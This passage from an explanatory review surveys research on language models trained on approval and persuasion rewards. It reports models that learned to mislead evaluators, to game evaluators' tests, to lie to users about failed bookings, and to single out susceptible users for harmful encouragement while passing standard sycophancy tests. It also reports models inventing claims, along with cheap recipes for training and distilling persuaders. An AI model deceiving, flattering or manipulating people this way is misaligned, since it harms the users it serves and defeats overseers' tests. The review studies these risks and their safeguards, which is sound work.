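| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
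| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human approval hardly made the models more accurate. The models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

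In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had little chance of answering the story questions correctly, because the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information. The reward model never received the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories and switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut about a third of the problems.

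Wen and colleagues' results show what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, not that RLHF normally makes models misleading. In that situation, a model can increase its approval only by being more persuasive. Trainers come close to that situation whenever they ask people to judge work the people can't check.

The results also provide little evidence of mentalizing. The models had no information about individual evaluators, and a program that handles simple inputs will pass most people's simple tests even if the programmer knows nothing about those people.

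### Singling out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on feedback from users played by a language model. The simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10, and training treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when told about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage such behavior because these users rewarded encouragement.

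Many real people would give a therapist better ratings for honest advice. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. Standard tests of sycophancy did not detect this, since the trained model scored about the same as the original. Gameable users were at risk despite being rare because the chatbot could learn a different response for each group, like a persuader that can distinguish sceptics from independents.

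Filtering the training data didn't reliably solve the problem. When another model removed harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of booking. Training on hidden-role games likewise replaced some falsehoods with partial lies.

### A cue or a model of a person

In the main experiment, the chatbot received a profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described traits such as being gullible or relying too much on the chatbot. Because this meant the chatbot didn't have to infer who was vulnerable, Williams and colleagues tried other ways of distinguishing the users, half of whom were gameable.

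In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had items such as a lucky red armband, and the others had items such as a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles described gullibility. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate, so the chatbot had learned to associate a cue with a response. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the chatbot more careful at first. If so, what the model had already learned about vulnerable people initially made it less likely to exploit them.

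Other versions had no profiles. When the users' messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to distinguish gameable users from the others after one message but succeeded in two-turn conversations. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so it must have detected some difference in how the users replied.

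This is the best evidence in the study that a model inferred vulnerability. But a simple rule, such as "if the user welcomes encouragement, give more", could produce the same result. A model of a person should also work when the usual cue is missing or misleading. Suppose a chatbot flatters users with red armbands, and one of them says that flattery annoys them. The chatbot would stop if it had a model of the user, but not if it relied on the colour. A chatbot that had learned which therapy users were easily led might also lie more readily to similar people about their bookings.

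The chatbot's written reasoning is a further hint. After training with 10% gameable users, the chatbot could cite a user's traits as the reason for treating that user differently, although this training had not included giving reasons. But it also nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

### Writing for an audience

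El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news. Twenty simulated readers with different biographies compared two versions of each message, wrote down their thoughts and chose a version. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the versions that most readers chose. In a variant of this training, the models also learned to predict the readers' thoughts.

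The table shows the results of that variant. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
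| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although most messages still contained none. The largest increase El and Zou report is 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

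But success and deception didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the false claims may therefore be a side effect of a more vivid style, and may not be what won people over, as in the experiments on political persuasion.

The training gave the models no reason to distinguish between readers, because each message went to all twenty and the majority decided the outcome. Practice at predicting the readers' thoughts is closer to training in understanding people, but in direct comparisons, models with this practice beat those without it by an average of only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the task. The models also weren't told which reader had which thought, so they could learn only how readers in general tend to react.

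### Approval from real users

One objection to these experiments is that they used small models, mostly simulated people and unusually strong incentives. Williams and colleagues' booking software always failed, for instance, and in another setting users who followed harmful advice went on to have a good experience. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be, and that a few susceptible users are enough for it to emerge. They found similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of comparisons, almost the same rate as the simulated readers.

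Meta trained a much larger model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on the reactions of real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The training rewarded replies that were likely to receive a heart emoji, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the number of hearts rose by 9.7% when this reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. The model's tone also became more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, it kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which suit the end of a conversation with any user. It probably learned to do this because users often give a heart when they close a conversation.

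A similar reward contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update that made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

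More recent evidence shows that excessive validation still occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for interactions that could distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the risk was higher for subjects such as relationships, and it increased over time. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. These figures don't show whether training on approval was the cause.

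None of these studies of real users tested whether a model had learned to single out susceptible people. That behavior is the most relevant to mentalizing, and the evidence for it still comes from simulations.

### Where sycophancy comes from

If training on approval teaches models to flatter, sycophancy should increase when that training begins. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a user with a false belief,

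change in agreement = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w

where p is the original model's probability of agreeing, w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of answers that agree and answers that don't, and w is the average weight of all answers. If p is 0.3, w₁ is 1.5 and w₀ is 1, then w is 1.15 and agreement rises by about 0.09, from 30% to 39%. If the model never agrees with the false belief to begin with, there is nothing to amplify. If raters prefer corrections, w₁ is smaller than w₀ and agreement falls.

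Raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. When a user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, raters in the third collection, Chatbot Arena, favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while the raters from five countries slightly favoured disagreement. Whether training on approval rewards flattery therefore depends partly on which raters the trainers ask and how they ask them.

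Much of the sycophancy also appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three open models three sycophancy tests at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the later preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned from stored pairs of better and worse answers, so the results provide little evidence about training on live reactions like those that Meta and OpenAI used.

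Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two forms of sycophancy have different origins. Models were influenced by someone's wrong answer in a prompt even before they had any training as assistants. They gave more weight to a professor than to someone who was usually wrong, so they had learned from text to take account of who was speaking. The tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects developed mainly during later training. If the user named an alternative, most models from the later stages gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as often as ones they had barely favoured. This looks more like a habit of giving in than a judgment about whether the user might be right.

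Personal information can make models more sycophantic, but models don't seem to need an accurate picture of the user to become so. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier user conversation also raised it, even one with someone else, whereas a long analytical text on other topics slightly lowered it. The models became more agreeable partly because the setting was personal.

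## How easily could manipulative skills spread through such training?

Training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Someone could also deliberately train a model to manipulate, or copy the skill from a model that already has it. The evidence on transfer has different implications for each route.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. An AI system rewarded for raising agreement receives the same reward whichever method it uses.

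### Training a persuader on purpose

Deliberately training a model to persuade takes little computing power. Han and colleagues trained ToMAP's persuader on four workstation graphics cards, with a fifth running the listener. The 200 training steps took about 400 seconds each, or about 22 hours. The full system needed a second run, because its classifier learned from conversations recorded while the researchers trained a persuader on reward alone. The 18,200 training examples came from a public dataset, and the code is also public. The Qwen persuader has only three billion parameters, but it raised agreement by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o and 17.0 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

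Han and colleagues warn that such models could manipulate opinions or spread misinformation. They promise to control the release of their models and to include guidelines that discourage misuse, but anyone can use the published code to train another such model.

ToMAP's listeners were language models, but persuading people may require data about people. Hackenburg and colleagues' reply selector, for example, learned from more than 56,000 conversations with people. Collecting people's reactions may therefore cost a manipulator more than the computing, though companies with many users already have such data.

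Narrow transfer offers little protection against deliberate training. A fraudster selling a fake investment only needs a model that can persuade likely victims of that fraud, even if it can't bargain or teach. Zhang and colleagues found that improvements in influence depended on rewards for specific effects, such as votes for a chosen player. A fraudster can easily define such an effect, for instance a payment.

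### Copying a trained model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Hua and colleagues used it to combine their negotiation specialists in a single model. The student played the games itself. For each word it wrote, the specialist in that game supplied its own probabilities for the next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The researchers measured how much of each specialist's advantage the student gained:

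share recovered = (student after − student before) / (specialist − student before)

The table shows the results after 60 training steps. The specialists had trained for up to 200 steps each.

| Game | Student before | Specialist | Student after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 111% |
| Craigslist | 0.397 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 85% |
| Job Interview | 0.456 | 0.594 | 0.551 | 69% |
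| Calendar | 0.375 | 0.540 | 0.564 | 115% |
| Marketplace | 0.444 | 0.838 | 0.771 | 83% |

The average share is 92.6%, or 84.5% with each game capped at 100%. The researchers left out CaSiNo, where the student already matched the specialist. Copying was probably easier than usual here because the student and all its teachers started as the same Qwen3 model.

This method needs the teacher's word probabilities, which companies seldom reveal in full. But a student can also learn from a closed model's text. After learning from GPT-5.2's moves and reasoning, the small model closed about four-fifths of the gap to GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.567 in the same four games.

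Copying does not always transfer a skill. Neither reinforcement learning nor distillation from the specialist taught the untrained model to haggle on Craigslist, so it had to imitate example negotiations first. The teacher model also has to be better than the student. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen persuader on its own successful conversations, its average effect rose only from 11.8 to 12.5 points.

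Hua and colleagues used imitation to copy bargaining skills, but their method isn't specific to bargaining, so it would probably work for manipulation too. Imitation may even spread deception more widely than reward does. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, fine-tuning on stronger models' play improved deception against a new opponent, but subsequent reinforcement learning did not.

### Side effects of ordinary training

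Training a model to sell, negotiate or tutor might accidentally make it more manipulative. Skills transferred only narrowly between negotiation games, which suggests that such training won't usually produce a skilled manipulator. None of the tutoring experiments tested whether the tutors also became better at persuading people of falsehoods.

Bad habits seem to spread more easily than skill. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices in 3.7% of its messages before training and in 29.6% after imitating example negotiations. The game provides no information about comparable prices, so the buyer must have made up some of these claims. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors also invented more claims when selling a house, and training on hidden-role games made a model more evasive with customers. No one showed that any of these models had become better at manipulating people outside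 its training task.

Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had asked it to persuade, but it was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The report doesn't identify the cause, so this isn't evidence about social rewards in particular.

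### Dual use and auditing

On one view, any skill at influencing people can be used to help or harm them. Noticing that a patient fears side effects helps a doctor address the fear, but it would also help a fraudster exploit it. Honest and dishonest persuaders may even use the same techniques. ToMAP's training made its persuader look for common ground, concede points and answer objections in advance more often, and appeal to emotion less. Reasonable debaters do the same, but these habits would also help someone argue for a false claim. If this view is right, trainers can't remove the dangerous part of the skill and keep the rest.

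A model can use social reading without influencing anyone. For example, an assistant could warn its user that a seller's "final offer" is probably a bluff. Since Zhang and colleagues found social reading easier to improve than social influence, this kind of training might help defenders more than manipulators. But manipulators also benefit from reading people well. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did the most harm to users they could identify as susceptible.

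More optimistically, specialized skills may be easier to audit. If a model has learned only to sell cars, an auditor can test it on selling cars and needn't worry much about elections. King reports some support for this from nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Researchers told models to manipulate participants on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success in one domain didn't predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health.

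The same specialization makes a model harder to audit when nobody knows what it has specialized in. An auditor who tests it on health could miss that it manipulates investors. The target also matters, since He and colleagues' model was much better at deceiving the opponent it had trained against than a new opponent. Specialization therefore helps an auditor who knows the training task and partners. A company can disclose that information, but someone who trains a model to commit fraud won't.

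### What developers test

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company calls the level exploratory. It recommends the same security against model theft as for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, but nothing stricter, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an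 improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 610 participants in the UK. Some talked with the model, which was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause. The model had more effect than the cards on most measures but stayed well below the level that would trigger further investigation.

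This design is strong because it uses real people and measures behaviour as well as opinion. But the researchers only gave the model instructions and didn't train it to manipulate. Training can matter much more than instructions. ToMAP's persuader, for example, benefited from information about its listener only after training. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do after deliberate training, and this limitation matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain.

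xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much narrower test. In a game called MakeMeSay, the model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it does badly even at this simple task. But if success in one domain doesn't predict success in another, failure at a word game is weak evidence about investment fraud.

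OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The company removed it in April 2025, arguing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A safety researcher from outside the company told Fortune (2025) that relying on terms of service seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test before release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* again includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

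### What the law covers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models singles out the same four risks, which may be why manipulation has returned to OpenAI's documents. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce the four risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small persuasion and negotiation models in these experiments fall far below that threshold.

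Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some manipulative systems, whatever their size. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A system that has the effect of distorting behaviour in this way is covered even if that was not its objective, so a company may be liable for a side effect of training.

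The ban requires significant harm, which excludes a lot of manipulation. It probably doesn't cover a buyer that invents a market price to save $20, though it might cover a chatbot that encourages a gambling addict. The ban also applies only to systems that people sell or use, so it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a training recipe. Fraudsters are already breaking other laws, so they have little reason to obey this one.

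### Safeguards in the reward

A trainer can subtract a penalty for false statements from the reward. Suppose an honest argument raises a listener's agreement by 0.15 and the same argument with an invented statistic raises it by 0.25. If a judge catches 40% of invented statistics and the penalty for each one caught is λ, the dishonest version's average reward is 0.25 − 0.4λ. The honest version gets a higher reward only if λ is greater than 0.25. If the judge catches fewer invented statistics, the penalty must be larger, and true statements that the judge wrongly flags then lose more reward.

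Such penalties made Wei and colleagues' prosecutors less dishonest but also less persuasive. Macina and colleagues' tutors became less accurate without the penalties. ToMAP's reward includes no such penalty. Han and colleagues instructed their persuader to avoid unverified information, but its reward did not depend on whether it complied.

xAI lowers the reward during training when a judge model finds deception or other harmful behaviour. On a test of lying under pressure, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases and Grok 4 in 43%. But xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement, and it doesn't report a comparison with the same model trained without the penalty.

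A penalty for falsehoods may also encourage half-truths. The model in He and colleagues' study moved from false statements to evasion without any such penalty, and a penalty would give a model another reason to do so. A trainer could instead reward a persuader only when the listener's belief becomes more accurate, as some teaching rewards do. That would also discourage misleading omissions, but it works only for questions with known answers.

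Training with varied partners keeps a model from relying on one listener's quirks, so its behaviour in training should be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But it can also help the model influence more people. Cheng and colleagues' persuaders became more effective after training with varied listeners, but the researchers didn't test whether the persuaders also became more honest. Partners that punish bad behaviour, like the one that taught Piche and colleagues' model to cooperate, are more promising.

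Testing a model outside its training game can reveal side effects before release, though it doesn't change what the model learns. Such tests revealed invented claims in Wei and colleagues' study and evasion in He and colleagues' study. Hua and colleagues tested each specialist in five other games but compared only the scores, so their results don't show whether the buyer that invented prices also invented job offers or meetings. They could have checked just by having a judge model read the conversations they already had.
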